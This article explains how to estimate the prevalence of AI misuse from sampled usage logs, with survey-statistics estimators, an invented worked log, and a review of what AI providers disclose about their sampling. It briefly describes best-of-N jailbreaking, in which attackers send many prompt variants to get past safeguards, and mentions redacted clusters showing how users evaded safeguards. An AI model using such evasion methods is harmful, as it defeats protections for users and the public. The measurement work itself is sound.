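# Estimating how often AI systems are misused from logs sampled at unknown rates: design-based and model-based inference

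## What is being estimated, and how does a usage log become a sample?

Misuse prevalence is the share of a stated population of conversations, accounts or outputs that breaks a stated usage rule in a stated period. The companies behind AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude forbid certain uses, for instance generating disinformation or child abuse images. To measure how often people break these rules, they keep records of some of the traffic (a usage log) and have people or other AI systems label part of it. Estimating misuse across all traffic therefore requires a way to generalize from the labelled sample to the rest, and survey statistics offers two. Design-based inference weights each sampled record using its known chance of selection, while model-based inference predicts the labels of unsampled records from assumptions about how misuse is distributed across the traffic. Both run into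 problems when the provider did not record, or will not disclose, how likely each record was to end up in the log.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, asked AI companies to define each category of harmful output and report how often it occurred in each period. They thought this feasible because estimating a frequency takes only a small sample. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024) adds that companies do not detect every violation, and points to social media companies, which estimate the total by sampling posts uniformly at random. That is good advice for logs that have yet to be collected, but it helps less with a log that has already been sampled in another way.

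### What counts, and out of what

An estimated rate can depend heavily on whether the unit is the user or the message. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) concerns users in distress rather than misuse, but it gives figures for both units. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared for 0.07% of the users active in a given week and in 0.01% of messages. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures were 0.15% and 0.03%. The per-user figures are five to seven times higher because a single such message is enough to count the user. The per-message rate can instead be higher if the accounts that misuse the system send far more messages than average and nearly all of those messages are misuse. For suicide, OpenAI gave 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, but these two figures are not directly comparable because the user figure covers only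 explicit indicators, while the message figure also includes implicit ones.

Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, got several figures from a single log. They searched 777,453 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection from websites where people try out and compare chatbots, for hostility, coercion and requests for toxic content. They used two detectors, a list of word patterns and the dataset's moderation labels. At least one detector flagged 4.96% of user turns (a turn is one message from the user) and 6.82% of conversations. Some conversations contain several of the roughly 74,000 flagged turns. If each flagged turn had been in a separate conversation, 9.6% of conversations would have been flagged. About 37% of the flagged turns exactly repeat an earlier one, so counting only distinct texts would give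 another figure.

The figure changed more with the rule than with the unit. The word patterns alone flagged 2.12% of turns and the moderation labels 3.65%, with little overlap between them. Zeng and colleagues estimated 0.90% of turns after narrowing the question to mistreatment aimed at the assistant and correcting for false alarms. They warn against treating any of these figures as the rate for deployed systems in general, because people visit a comparison site partly to provoke the models.

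Period and denominator need stating as well. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest does it. Prevalence there is the share of one day's views that went to violating content, under the policy in force on that day:

θ = Σ CⱼYⱼ / Σ Cⱼ

where Cⱼ is the number of views that item j received and Yⱼ is 1 if the item breaks the policy and 0 otherwise. An item that nobody saw adds nothing, and a policy change can move the series without any user behaving differently. If the unit is the account, even the length of the period changes the answer. Suppose that 0.1% of a fixed pool of accounts misuse a system in any given week. Over four weeks the share is still 0.1% if the same accounts come back each time, and 0.4% if new ones take their place.

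Some misuse lies mainly in a pattern across conversations. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. *Clio* (2024), on Anthropic's system for finding patterns in the use of Claude, reports many accounts requesting search-engine keywords on the same topic. Anthropic's staff concluded that the abuse was coordinated only after looking into the accounts. A labeller who read those conversations one at a time would probably not have flagged any of them.

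### From traffic to a published figure

A conversation can count towards a percentage only if it is eligible for the log. The public log described in *WildChat* (2024) contains only conversations with people who agreed twice, before the chat window opened, to the collection and sharing of their data. Someone planning fraud might leave when asked to agree, but nobody could check this from the log. At the other extreme, OpenAI promises business customers with a zero data retention agreement that it will not keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). Its new monitoring system for these customers passes on the type of a suspected violation, but not the text.

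Retention is the next step, and it is where logs begin to over-represent misuse. When a consumer deletes a chat, Anthropic removes it from storage within 30 days, but it may keep a chat that its automated systems flagged for up to two years, according to *How long do you store my data?* For software developers, Anthropic's *API and data retention* says that the company by default keeps no conversation content, except for 30 days for its most capable models, but may keep flagged sessions for up to two years, even under a zero-retention agreement. A sample drawn from what remains after six months therefore comes from a population that has lost ordinary conversations faster than suspicious ones. OpenAI ordinarily keeps developers' traffic in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, according to its *Your data* page, and under one special arrangement it may retain flagged content together with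 a sample of requests. The page does not give the size of that sample.

Then somebody selects records for labelling, either uniformly or by favouring records that look risky, which saves labour when violations are rare. Dobi and colleagues are more likely to draw an item the more views it has and the higher its risk score from Pinterest's safety models, but they never use the score as a label. They add a small constant to the score so that every item has some chance of being drawn, and they give items without a score a typical one, such as the day's median, so that new content is not excluded.

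Labelling assigns each selected record a value, but the text of a conversation may not be enough to determine it. Nicholas (2024), in *Grounding AI Policy*, mentions a user who asks a chatbot to write an email requesting an outstanding payment. The email could be a phishing scam or an awkward note to an acquaintance about money, and the log would look the same in either case.

The last step is suppression before publication. Pinterest treats its absolute levels for sensitive policies as confidential, so Dobi and colleagues show an illustrative trend that starts at 100 and give no percentages. *WildChat* held back 14,743 conversations for a benchmark, about 1.4% of the collection, and released the other 1,039,785.

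Losses at the eligibility and retention steps are more serious than unequal chances at the selection step. Unequal chances do little harm if they are recorded, because weighting can correct for them. But weighting cannot make up for a conversation that was excluded before selection, since it had no chance of being sampled.

### Frame, inclusion probability, estimator

The frame is the set of records from which a sample could have been drawn. For a usage log, it is the records that remain after eligibility and retention rules are applied. *Design-based Inference* describes an American election poll whose frame included only people with a car or a telephone. Those with neither overwhelmingly supported Roosevelt, and their absence accounts for much of the poll's error.

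The inclusion probability, π, is the chance that the sampling rule selects a given record. Gregoire's *Design-based and model-based inference in survey sampling* defines it as the sum of the probabilities of all the possible samples that contain the record. If the rule draws n records from N with all samples equally likely, π is n/N for every record. If the rule favours flagged conversations, π varies between records.

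An estimator is a rule for computing a number from a sample. The simplest is the raw share, the number of misuse records in the log divided by the total number of records. An estimator's bias is the gap between its average over all possible samples and the true value, and its standard error is how far individual results typically fall from that average. Gregoire objects to the phrase "biased sampling" for any design that gives every record some chance of selection, because bias is a property of the estimator. In practice, the same sample, drawn with unequal probabilities, can give a badly wrong answer with one estimator and a good one with another.

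### An invented log

For example, suppose a provider has 1,000,000 conversations in a month. A risk classifier, an automated system that flags conversations as likely misuse, flags 20,000 of them. The provider draws 5,000 flagged and 5,000 unflagged conversations at random, and the resulting log contains exactly the expected number of misuse cases.

| | Flagged | Unflagged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
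| Conversations | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Misuse among them | 2,000 | 980 | 2,980 |
| Records in the log | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Misuse in the log | 500 | 5 | 505 |
| Inclusion probability | 25% | 0.51% | differs by group |

Assume, until labelling errors come up, that reviewers label every record correctly.

True prevalence is 2,980 in a million, or 0.298%. A provider that counted every flag as misuse would report 2%. If reviewers checked every flag and the provider counted only the confirmed ones, it would report 0.2%, which misses the third of misuse that the classifier did not catch. The raw share of misuse in the log is 505 in 10,000, or 5.05%, about seventeen times the true prevalence.

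Drawing the log this way gives reviewers 505 cases of misuse to study, whereas 10,000 conversations picked uniformly would have contained only about 30. But the log's raw share of misuse overestimates the true rate. If the provider redrew the log many times by the same rule, that share would vary around 5.05% with a standard error of about 0.19 percentage points, while its bias would be 4.75 points. A larger log drawn in the same proportions would reduce the standard error but not the bias. Removing the bias requires a weighted estimator, which uses the bottom row of the table.

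### Two sources of randomness

What divides design-based from model-based inference is where the randomness comes from.

In design-based inference, the randomness comes from the draw. The million conversations are fixed, including the 2,980 that are misuse, and chance decides only which ones enter the log. Bias and standard error then describe all the logs that the same rule could have produced from this population. Brus, in *Design-based, model-based, and model-assisted approach for sampling and inference*, explains that every record must have a positive inclusion probability, and that the analyst must know that probability at least for the records drawn. The analyst then need not assume anything about how misuse is distributed across the traffic. Kalton (2023), in *Probability vs. Nonprobability Sampling*, credits a 1934 paper by the statistician Jerzy Neyman with shifting the field towards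 this approach, which most national statistical offices now use for their major surveys.

Model-based inference treats the log as fixed and the population as random. Whether a conversation is misuse is modelled as the outcome of a random process. For example, flagged conversations might be misuse with one probability and unflagged ones with another. The analyst fits the model to the 10,000 labelled records and uses it to predict the remaining 990,000. The calculation doesn't use the inclusion probabilities, which is attractive when nobody knows them, but how the records were selected still matters. Selection may depend on characteristics that the model includes, such as the flag, but as Gregoire notes, it must not carry information about the outcome itself. Brus simulated a violation of this condition by sampling a field of values with a model mean of 10 in a way that favoured high values.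 A standard prediction method, unbiased under its own model, gave predictions that were 0.48 too high on average across the field.

If reviewers labelled all million conversations, a design-based analyst and a model-based analyst would both know the month's prevalence exactly. The design-based analyst would have no uncertainty left, but the model-based analyst would still be unsure of the probabilities behind that prevalence, which matter to anyone interested in next month.

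Suppose an outside analyst receives only the 10,000 records. Even if each record carries its flag, the analyst can see only that 10% of the flagged conversations in the log are misuse and 0.1% of the unflagged ones. Both shares also hold for the full traffic. But the records don't include the sampling rates of 25% and 0.51%, and the analyst can't infer them from the even split between the groups. The same log could have come from a million conversations of which the classifier flagged half, with the provider drawing 1% from each group. That population would contain 50,500 cases of misuse, a true prevalence of 5.05%. An analyst who treated the log as a uniform sample would report a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4.6% to 5.5%, which is correct for this second population and far too high for the first. Design-based inference alone can't solve this problem, and *Bayes, buttressed by design-based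 ideas, is the best overarching paradigm* lists its lack of guidance on samples without known selection probabilities among its main limitations. To tell the two populations apart, the analyst would need the provider's count of conversations the classifier flagged in the whole month.

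## What do AI providers disclose about how they sample their logs?

Providers usually say which products a sample came from and how many conversations it contained. They less often say how likely each conversation was to be sampled, and they rarely publish a misuse rate together with the sampling rule used to produce it. Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and civil-society groups, concluded in a 2026 review that the public knows more than ever about how people use AI but still doesn't know how common the harms are.

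Most of the detail comes from a handful of publications. *Clio* lists the samples that Anthropic drew in late 2024. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, classified messages from OpenAI's consumer users. OpenAI has continued those statistics as Signals, and its *Download data and methodology* page explains the sampling for data up to December 2025. In the page's current version, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) refer readers to a separate data dictionary. Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI in the Enterprise*, studied M365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office work. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) covers three samples that outside researchers analysed. The table also includes OpenAI's October 2025 figures on users in distress.

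| Study | Traffic covered | Left out | Draw and size | Labelling and suppression | Missing for a misuse estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Clio*, general usage | Claude.ai Free and Pro, 17–24 October 2024 | Business and zero-retention customers | Uniform over conversations; 1,000,000 | Claude summarises and groups conversations; no small groups | An overall misuse rate |
| Chatterji and colleagues | ChatGPT consumer plans, May 2024–June 2025 | Under-18s, logged-out users, banned accounts, people who opted out of training | One random message per sampled conversation; about 1.1 million conversations | A model applies fixed categories; results on jobs and education only for groups of 100 or more | Any misuse category |
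| OpenAI, Signals | ChatGPT consumer plans, July 2024–December 2025 | Under-18s, banned accounts, deleted chats, people who opted out of training | Uniform over messages; 100,000 a month | A model applies fixed categories; random noise in the published figures | Sampling rate of the source table |
| Counts and colleagues, user intents | M365 Copilot Chat, 16–22 February 2026 | Data restricted to the EU, educational institutions | One random prompt per conversation; 175,274 | A model applies fixed categories; at least 5 users from 5 customers behind each figure | Any misuse category |
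| Counts and colleagues, work activities | M365 Copilot Chat, 14–21 February 2026 | Same | 15,000 conversations a day; 105,000 | Same, and no activity below 0.05% | Daily traffic totals |
| Anthropic, 2026 pilot | Claude.ai and Claude Code consumer plans, April–May 2026 | Team, Enterprise and API customers | Random; three samples of about 250,000 | Claude answers the researchers' questions; no small groups, some redactions | Reasons for the redactions, with a count for each |
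| OpenAI, users in distress | ChatGPT, an unnamed week | Not stated | Not stated | Automated detection | Selection rule, sample size, margin of error |

### How the draw works

A uniform sample is the easiest to work with. If every conversation in the frame has the same chance of selection, the share of misuse in the sample estimates the share in the frame, and the analyst doesn't need to know that chance. A provider can therefore keep its total traffic secret and still give outsiders a usable percentage. But it has to say what unit it sampled, such as conversations or messages, because the share of misuse depends on the unit.

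Anthropic used both kinds of draw in *Clio*. For the overview of general usage and for a check on its safety classifiers, it drew conversations uniformly. For a comparison of languages, it drew Claude's replies uniformly and then kept one copy of each conversation that those replies came from. A conversation with m replies has m chances of getting in. If each reply has a small probability f of selection, independently of the others, the conversation's inclusion probability is

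π = 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ ≈ mf

A conversation with twenty replies is thus about twenty times as likely to enter the sample as one with a single reply. If the misuse conversations in the invented month had twice as many replies as the others on average, misuse would make up about 0.59% of a sample drawn this way, although its true share is 0.298%. Because *Clio* states the sampling rule, an analyst who had the number of replies in each conversation could correct for this.

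Between publications, OpenAI changed how it samples messages. Chatterji and colleagues describe their primary sample as a random selection of messages. According to OpenAI, they sampled conversations uniformly and then picked one message at random from each, so a message in a fifty-message conversation was one-fiftieth as likely to be selected as a message in a one-message conversation. Signals samples messages uniformly, and OpenAI notes that some of the reported shares differ as a result.

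Even the reported size of the earlier study varies by source. Harvard gives about 1.1 million conversations and OpenAI gives 1.5 million, while the news article *What ChatGPT Users Want* reports 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations. Sampling one message per conversation could not produce the article's two figures. The larger totals may include samples beyond the primary one.

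Microsoft's sample of work activities takes a fixed 15,000 conversations a day, so a conversation on a quiet day is more likely to be sampled. If each weekday had 190,000 conversations and each weekend day 25,000, weekends would hold 5% of the week's traffic but 29% of the sample. Anything people do more at weekends, perhaps including some kinds of misuse, would look more common than it is. Seven daily totals would be enough to correct this, but Counts and colleagues don't give them.

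Signals has a similar gap at an earlier stage of sampling. OpenAI draws its messages from a table that is already a sample, taken at a rate that has changed over time. It adjusts the weights to match total message volumes, so it must know either the rates or the totals. If the rate was constant within a month, it doesn't affect that month's percentages, but it matters when pooling several months.

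### Exclusions that may depend on misuse

A random sample still misses misuse if the provider has already removed the people responsible for it. For Signals, OpenAI removes messages from accounts that it has since banned or deactivated, along with deleted conversations and all messages from users who opted out of training. *How People Use ChatGPT* made similar exclusions, and United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* adds that it left out logged-out users. These choices are reasonable for a study of ordinary use, but excluding banned accounts removes the ones against which OpenAI had the strongest evidence of misuse and leaves the violations that it overlooked or judged too minor for a ban.

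Removing banned accounts could also create a false trend. If OpenAI checks for bans only once, when it extracts the data, an account banned in December loses its July messages too. Accounts that misused the system in July would have had five more months to get caught than those that first did so in December, so misuse would appear to rise in the remaining messages even if it had been constant. OpenAI does not say when it applies the exclusion.

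The effect of deletion is harder to judge, because users delete chats themselves and their reasons are unknown. In 2025, as the defendant in a copyright case, OpenAI offered to sample millions of ChatGPT conversations confidentially to find out whether those marked for deletion contained unusually many attempts to get round news sites' paywalls. The news outlets suing it replied that the plan would not produce statistically reliable results (Whitford, 2025, *OpenAI chat sampling plan not statistically reliable, news outlets tell US court*). Showing that a log without deleted chats represents the traffic as a whole would require a comparison of this kind, done well.

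Some studies also limit the subjects they cover. The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on the occupations and tasks for which people use Claude, concentrates on work. When AI Observatory researchers applied Anthropic's filter to their own collection of chatbot conversations, it discarded 48% of them, and the discarded conversations were more often about health, relationships and adult topics, according to ZURB. Anthropic's usage policy prohibits sexually explicit content, so a misuse rate calculated after filtering would probably miss much of that content.

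Minimum-size thresholds similarly exclude rare categories. Counts and colleagues drop any work activity that makes up less than 0.05% of the total, to guard against false detections. This is sensible when the classifier chooses among hundreds of activities, but the same threshold would have excluded OpenAI's estimate that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

### Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers

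In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies of Claude usage: a laboratory at Stanford, another at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The researchers wrote questions, and Claude answered them for every conversation in the sample, using Anthropic Insights, a system formerly called Clio. For open-ended questions, the software then clustered similar answers, and Claude described each cluster. The researchers received the descriptions and counts but never saw a conversation.

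Each group had its own random sample from a fixed window in April and May. Stanford and Oxford each got about 250,000 conversations from Claude.ai, and METR got about 250,000 from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. All came from people on the Free, Pro and Max plans. The sampling frame for Claude Code was narrower still, since it included only users who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. People writing malware might be less willing to agree, but Anthropic publishes no comparison between users who agreed and those who didn't.

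Rare behaviour could disappear at the next step, when Anthropic leaves out of its results any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. It also merges some small clusters into larger ones, which keeps their conversations in the count but under a broader description, so a reader may no longer recognise them as misuse. For questions with a fixed set of answers, a reader can sometimes recover a suppressed count by subtraction. In Anthropic's example, a cluster of 100 conversations is reported as 70% low frustration and 29% medium, so the one remaining conversation must have been high.

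Anthropic's staff then reviewed the cluster descriptions for quality, privacy and safety. They shared the vast majority of those describing misuse, but redacted those describing how users got round the safeguards. In Stanford's data, they redacted or removed 1.9% of the open-ended clusters, which accounted for 4.28% of conversations. The redacted or removed clusters accounted for 3.85% of conversations in Oxford's data and 2.96% in METR's. Oxford's figure excludes one question. Anthropic withdrew all the results for that question because it suspected that a badly worded prompt had made them misleading. In its announcement of the pilot, Anthropic (2026) says that it told the researchers which clusters it had altered or removed, and why.

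The Stanford group describes the same step differently in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), writing that before sharing the data, Anthropic removed fewer than 5% of conversations for not complying with its usage policies.

| | Anthropic | Shao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic took out | Descriptions of clusters, and some whole clusters | Conversations |
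| Reason | Mainly that they showed how to get round safeguards | Breach of usage policies |
| Other misuse | Mostly still in the data | Presumably gone |
| Amount | 4.28% of conversations | Under 5% |

If Anthropic removed every violation it found, the 4.28% is a rough estimate of misuse prevalence, and the data that Stanford received contain only the violations that Anthropic missed. If Anthropic mostly left misuse in, the figure is of little use for estimating prevalence. It counts every conversation in an affected cluster, whether or not that conversation broke a rule, and it may include clusters withdrawn for quality or privacy reasons.

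Anthropic's account is probably the accurate one, because its staff carried out the review and the sample size fits. Shao and colleagues report 249,834 conversations, almost exactly the 250,000 that Anthropic says it drew. Removing 4.28% of 250,000 would have left about 239,300. Anthropic also reviewed the results after Claude had sorted the conversations into a separate set of clusters for each question, so withholding a cluster under one question need not remove its conversations from the answers to another.

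In the invented month, the estimated prevalence of misuse differs considerably between the two descriptions. Suppose the provider removes some of the 1,000,000 conversations and shares results for the rest. If it removes 4.28% without regard to misuse, prevalence stays at about 0.298%, because misuse and ordinary use shrink in proportion. If it removes the 2,000 cases of misuse that the classifier flagged, 980 remain among 998,000 conversations, and prevalence appears to be 0.098%, about a third of the true figure. If it removes only 300 cases that reveal ways around the safeguards, 2,680 remain among 999,700, and prevalence appears to be 0.268%. If it instead blanks out the descriptions of those 300 but leaves them in the count, an analyst who knows why they are blank can still calculate 0.298%.

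Anthropic's announcement of the pilot says that over half of Claude conversations involved people delegating consequential tasks, but the 56% that Shao and colleagues report covers only the conversations they could assess. Since 34% of all conversations contained no task to assess, the share of all conversations is about 37%.

Anthropic warns its partners not to read the size of a cluster as the rate of a harm. If a question asks Claude to name a problem in each conversation, Claude will name one, however small. The prompts that generate the descriptions also favour wording that makes harmful behaviour explicit. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Each conversation goes into only one cluster, although roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics, so a conversation in which a user asks for a recipe and then a phishing email could end up under recipes. Anthropic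 recommends classifiers with fixed categories for measuring prevalence.

### Published rates

For *Clio*, Anthropic drew 500,000 conversations uniformly, had Claude score each from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was, and compared the scores with flags from its safety classifiers. Either measure would have given a misuse rate for the whole sample, which was drawn by a known rule. *Clio* instead reports the correlation between the two measures across clusters, 0.71, and flag rates for a few individual clusters, such as 31% for one made up of unconstrained roleplay on sensitive themes.

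OpenAI published overall rates in its October 2025 figures on users in distress, but gave no sampling rule, sample size or margin of error. It may have run its detection system over all the traffic, in which case there was no sampling and the only errors came from labelling. OpenAI calls the estimates initial and says they may change materially as its definitions and methods develop. Some users and messages fall into more than one category, so readers can't add the rates together.

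Rounding alone can make a published rate uncertain by a factor of three. A rate given as 0.01% of messages could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015%. Chatterji and colleagues report that ChatGPT handled 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. At that volume, the range is 0.9 million to 2.7 million messages a week.

A later Anthropic study looked for conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs or decisions. Among 1.5 million conversations, it found the most common severe pattern in about 1 in 1,300, according to The Biggish's *Anthropic finds AI assistants distort reality in 1-in-1,300 conversations, rates climbing*. This rate measures harm to users, who may not have broken any rule.

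For misuse itself, providers more often publish enforcement counts. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. The January edition of the same page (Anthropic, 2026) gave 1.45 million for the previous six months. The eightfold rise could reflect more misuse or better detection. The total can also include accounts of people who used Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Estimating prevalence from the count would require the number of accounts active in the same period, and the estimate would still cover only the offenders whom Anthropic caught and banned.

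### Four reasons an outsider may lack the probabilities

The simplest case is a sampling rule that the provider knows and has published, which an outsider only has to apply. *Clio*'s uniform draws are an example. A published rule can also produce very unequal sampling rates. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) selected heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode solely by how many messages they sent, and ran classifiers over all of their conversations. For comparison, it classified a random sample of conversations from other users. Combining the two groups into one rate would require the size of each group among all users, just as using the invented log requires the month's count of flagged conversations.

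A provider may instead know the rule but not publish it. Signals is a partial case, since OpenAI uses unpublished information about its source table. *Clio* withholds the number of clusters for security reasons, because it would help someone running a coordinated campaign work out how large the campaign could grow before it formed its own cluster. Privacy is a weaker reason for keeping the sampling rule secret, because Anthropic's privacy analysis for the pilot assumes that an attacker knows the number of conversations, the length of the window and the criteria for inclusion. A provider that still didn't want to publish its rates could apply the weights itself and release only the weighted estimate.

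In other cases nobody recorded the sampling rule. Reviewers might add conversations to a log because they looked interesting, or an engineer might change a classifier's threshold without keeping a record of the old one. None of the studies above describes such a log, but an outsider could not distinguish it from one whose rule the provider keeps secret. OpenAI's page on users in distress, for example, states no sampling rule, but OpenAI may still have one on file. An auditor or regulator with the power to insist could obtain a secret rule. If the rule was never recorded, even the provider has to estimate the sampling probabilities or do without them.

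Finally, logs may not have been randomly selected, in which case there is no selection probability to disclose. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which shares its main title with OpenAI's study but covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, collected complete ChatGPT histories donated by recruited participants. As with WildChat, people who misuse the system could decline to take part, and in this study they could also withdraw later. Labelling a random subset of the donated conversations would give a sound estimate of misuse among the donors, but not among other users.

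A sample can also combine random and non-random steps. To compare industries, Counts and colleagues first selected 5 to 11 companies in each of banking, manufacturing and consulting, chosen because they used Copilot heavily. They then drew about 2,500 conversations a day at random from each industry's selected companies. The random step supports design-based inference about those companies. Extending the result to the rest of an industry requires assuming that its other companies use Copilot in the same way.

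## How do known inclusion probabilities fix the estimate?

A conversation that had a 1 in 196 chance of entering the log stands for 196 conversations in the full traffic. Weighting every misuse record in this way and adding up the weights gives an estimate of the total number of misuse cases:

T̂ = Σ yᵢ/πᵢ

The sum runs over the sampled records, yᵢ is 1 if record i is misuse and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the record's inclusion probability. Dividing T̂ by N, the number of records in the population, gives the prevalence. Statisticians call T̂ the Horvitz–Thompson estimator after a 1952 paper, although Rao and Fuller (2017), in *Sample survey theory and methods*, note that Narain had proposed it a year earlier. It showed that unequal chances of selection don't prevent unbiased estimation, though de Waal and Scholtus (2023), in *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years*, remark that the idea may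 look surprisingly simple with hindsight.

The proof is short. Let Iᵢ be 1 if record i enters the sample and 0 if it doesn't. The estimator is then a sum over the whole population, to which unsampled records contribute nothing:

T̂ = Σ Iᵢyᵢ/πᵢ

The labels yᵢ are fixed, so only the Iᵢ are random, and the average of Iᵢ over all possible samples is πᵢ by definition. Therefore

E[T̂] = Σ πᵢyᵢ/πᵢ = Σ yᵢ

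which is the true total. The argument would hold even if a single account were responsible for all the misuse. But it does need every πᵢ to be positive. If the provider in the invented example had labelled only flagged conversations, the 980 unflagged cases would have had no chance of selection, and the estimate would average 2,000 however many flagged conversations the reviewers read.

When inclusion probabilities are equal, the estimated prevalence is the raw share of misuse in the sample, which is why *On the Foundations of the Design-Based Approach* (2025) describes the estimator as a generalization of the sample mean.

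### The weighted estimate for the invented log

Each flagged record in the invented log has a weight of 4, and each unflagged record has a weight of 196. The estimate is

500/0.25 + 5/0.0051 ≈ 2,000 + 980 = 2,980 cases

or 0.298% of the million conversations, against a raw share of 5.05%. It matches the truth exactly only because the example gives the log the expected number of cases. To see how far another draw might land from the truth, the analyst needs the standard error. For a fixed number of random draws from each group, the estimated variance of a group's total is

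Nₕ²(1 − πₕ)pₕ(1 − pₕ)/(nₕ − 1)

where Nₕ is the number of conversations in the group, nₕ the number sampled, πₕ their ratio and pₕ the share of misuse among those sampled.

| | Flagged | Unflagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse found | 500 | 5 | 505 |
| Weight | 4 | 196 | |
| Estimated cases | 2,000 | 980 | 2,980 |
| Variance | 5,401 | 190,947 | 196,348 |
| Standard error | 73 | 437 | 443 |

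About 97% of the variance comes from the unflagged group, where the estimate depends on five records. Finding a sixth would have added 196 cases to the estimate, or 0.02 percentage points. Labelling all 20,000 flagged conversations, four times as many as before, would reduce the standard error only from 443 to 437.

The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from about 2,110 to 3,850 cases, or 0.21% to 0.38%. This is rough because it assumes errors follow a symmetrical bell curve, and the errors for a count as small as five are skewed. An exact binomial interval for five cases in 5,000 puts the unflagged total between about 320 and 2,290, compared with 120 to 1,840 under the bell curve. Adding the 2,000 flagged cases, and ignoring their much smaller error, gives an exact interval of about 2,320 to 4,290.

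The bell-curve interval does worst when the log contains very few unflagged cases. If it contained two instead of five, the estimate would be 2,392 and the interval would end at about 2,950, just below the true 2,980. If it contained none, the estimate would be 2,000 and the standard error only 73. About one in eight logs drawn by this rule would contain two or fewer unflagged cases.

### Why the variance needs joint probabilities

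The standard error also depends on which records tend to enter the log together. Aronow and Lopatto (2026), in *Minimax unbiased estimation for finite populations with bounded outcomes*, give a general formula that, for the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, becomes

Var(T̂) = Σᵢ yᵢ²(1 − πᵢ)/πᵢ + 2 Σᵢ<ⱼ yᵢyⱼ(πᵢⱼ − πᵢπⱼ)/(πᵢπⱼ)

The joint inclusion probability πᵢⱼ is the chance that records i and j both enter the sample. If the provider selects records independently, πᵢⱼ equals πᵢπⱼ and the second sum is zero.

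Sampling accounts instead of conversations can greatly increase the standard error, even if each conversation's inclusion probability stays the same. Suppose that the 2,980 misuse cases come from 298 accounts with ten each. If the provider keeps each conversation independently with a probability of 1%, the standard error is about 543 cases. If it instead keeps each account with a probability of 1%, along with all its conversations, the standard error rises to about 1,718, because the ten cases from an account are either all included or all excluded. An analyst who knew only the individual probabilities couldn't tell these designs apart and might report an interval less than a third as wide as it should be.

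The joint probabilities barely affect the standard error in the invented log. Drawing exactly 5,000 records from each group makes any two records in a group slightly less likely to appear together than if each were selected independently, but ignoring this would raise the standard error only from 443 to 444.

To estimate the variance from the sample, the analyst weights each pair of records by 1/πᵢⱼ, so every pair must have some chance of being selected together. A systematic sample, such as every hundredth conversation, breaks this condition because two neighbouring conversations can never both be selected. The estimate of prevalence is still unbiased if the starting point is random, but Rao and Fuller note that only model-based estimates of the variance are possible from such a sample.

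### The Hájek and Hansen–Hurwitz forms

The Hájek estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N:

θ̂ = Σ(yᵢ/πᵢ) / Σ(1/πᵢ)

An analyst can use it without knowing the population size. In the invented log, the weights add up to exactly 1,000,000, so it also gives 0.298%.

Multiplying all the inclusion probabilities by the same constant leaves the Hájek estimate unchanged. A provider that wants to keep its traffic volume secret could therefore publish only that a flagged conversation was 49 times as likely to be sampled as an unflagged one. With weights of 1 for flagged conversations and 49 for unflagged ones, the estimate is (500 + 5 × 49)/(5,000 + 5,000 × 49), or 745/250,000, again 0.298%.

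The Hájek form has a small bias, because its denominator is itself an estimate, but it is often more precise than Horvitz–Thompson even when N is known. *Inverse Probability Weighting* (Datta and Polson, 2026) summarizes a textbook's account of when this happens, which is if the values lie close to their mean, if the sample size varies by chance, or if records with large values have small inclusion probabilities. The choice of estimator matters little for rare misuse. If the provider in the invented example had selected conversations independently with the same probabilities, the standard error would have been about 444 cases with either estimator. For something that happens in half of all conversations, it would have been about 9,800 with Horvitz–Thompson and 6,900 with Hájek. Hájek's advantage was also larger for common outcomes in Datta and Polson's simulations. The mean squared error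 of Horvitz–Thompson was 4.3 times that of Hájek for outcomes with rates of 60% to 90%, but only 1.6 times for rates of 10% to 40%.

The Hansen–Hurwitz estimator, from 1943, is for sampling with replacement, where the same record can come up more than once:

T̂ = (1/m) Σ yᵢ/pᵢ

There are m draws, each with probability pᵢ of picking record i. Because the draws are independent, the analyst can estimate the variance from the spread of the values yᵢ/pᵢ, without joint probabilities. Because this is convenient, analysts also often use it as an approximation when a sample drawn without replacement is a small part of the population.

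### A documented design

Dobi and colleagues describe a system at Pinterest that measures views of posts that break content rules, rather than AI misuse. But they document every quantity the weighted estimate requires, and an AI provider could apply the same design to conversations.

Each post gets a sampling weight

w = Cᵃ(sᵇ + ε)

where C is its number of views that day, s its risk score and ε a small positive floor. Setting both exponents to 0 gives nearly uniform sampling, and setting a to 1 and b to 0 samples in proportion to views. In production Pinterest sets both to 1. Dobi and colleagues recommend setting the floor below the lowest score actually observed, so in practice it does little except guard against a probability of exactly zero.

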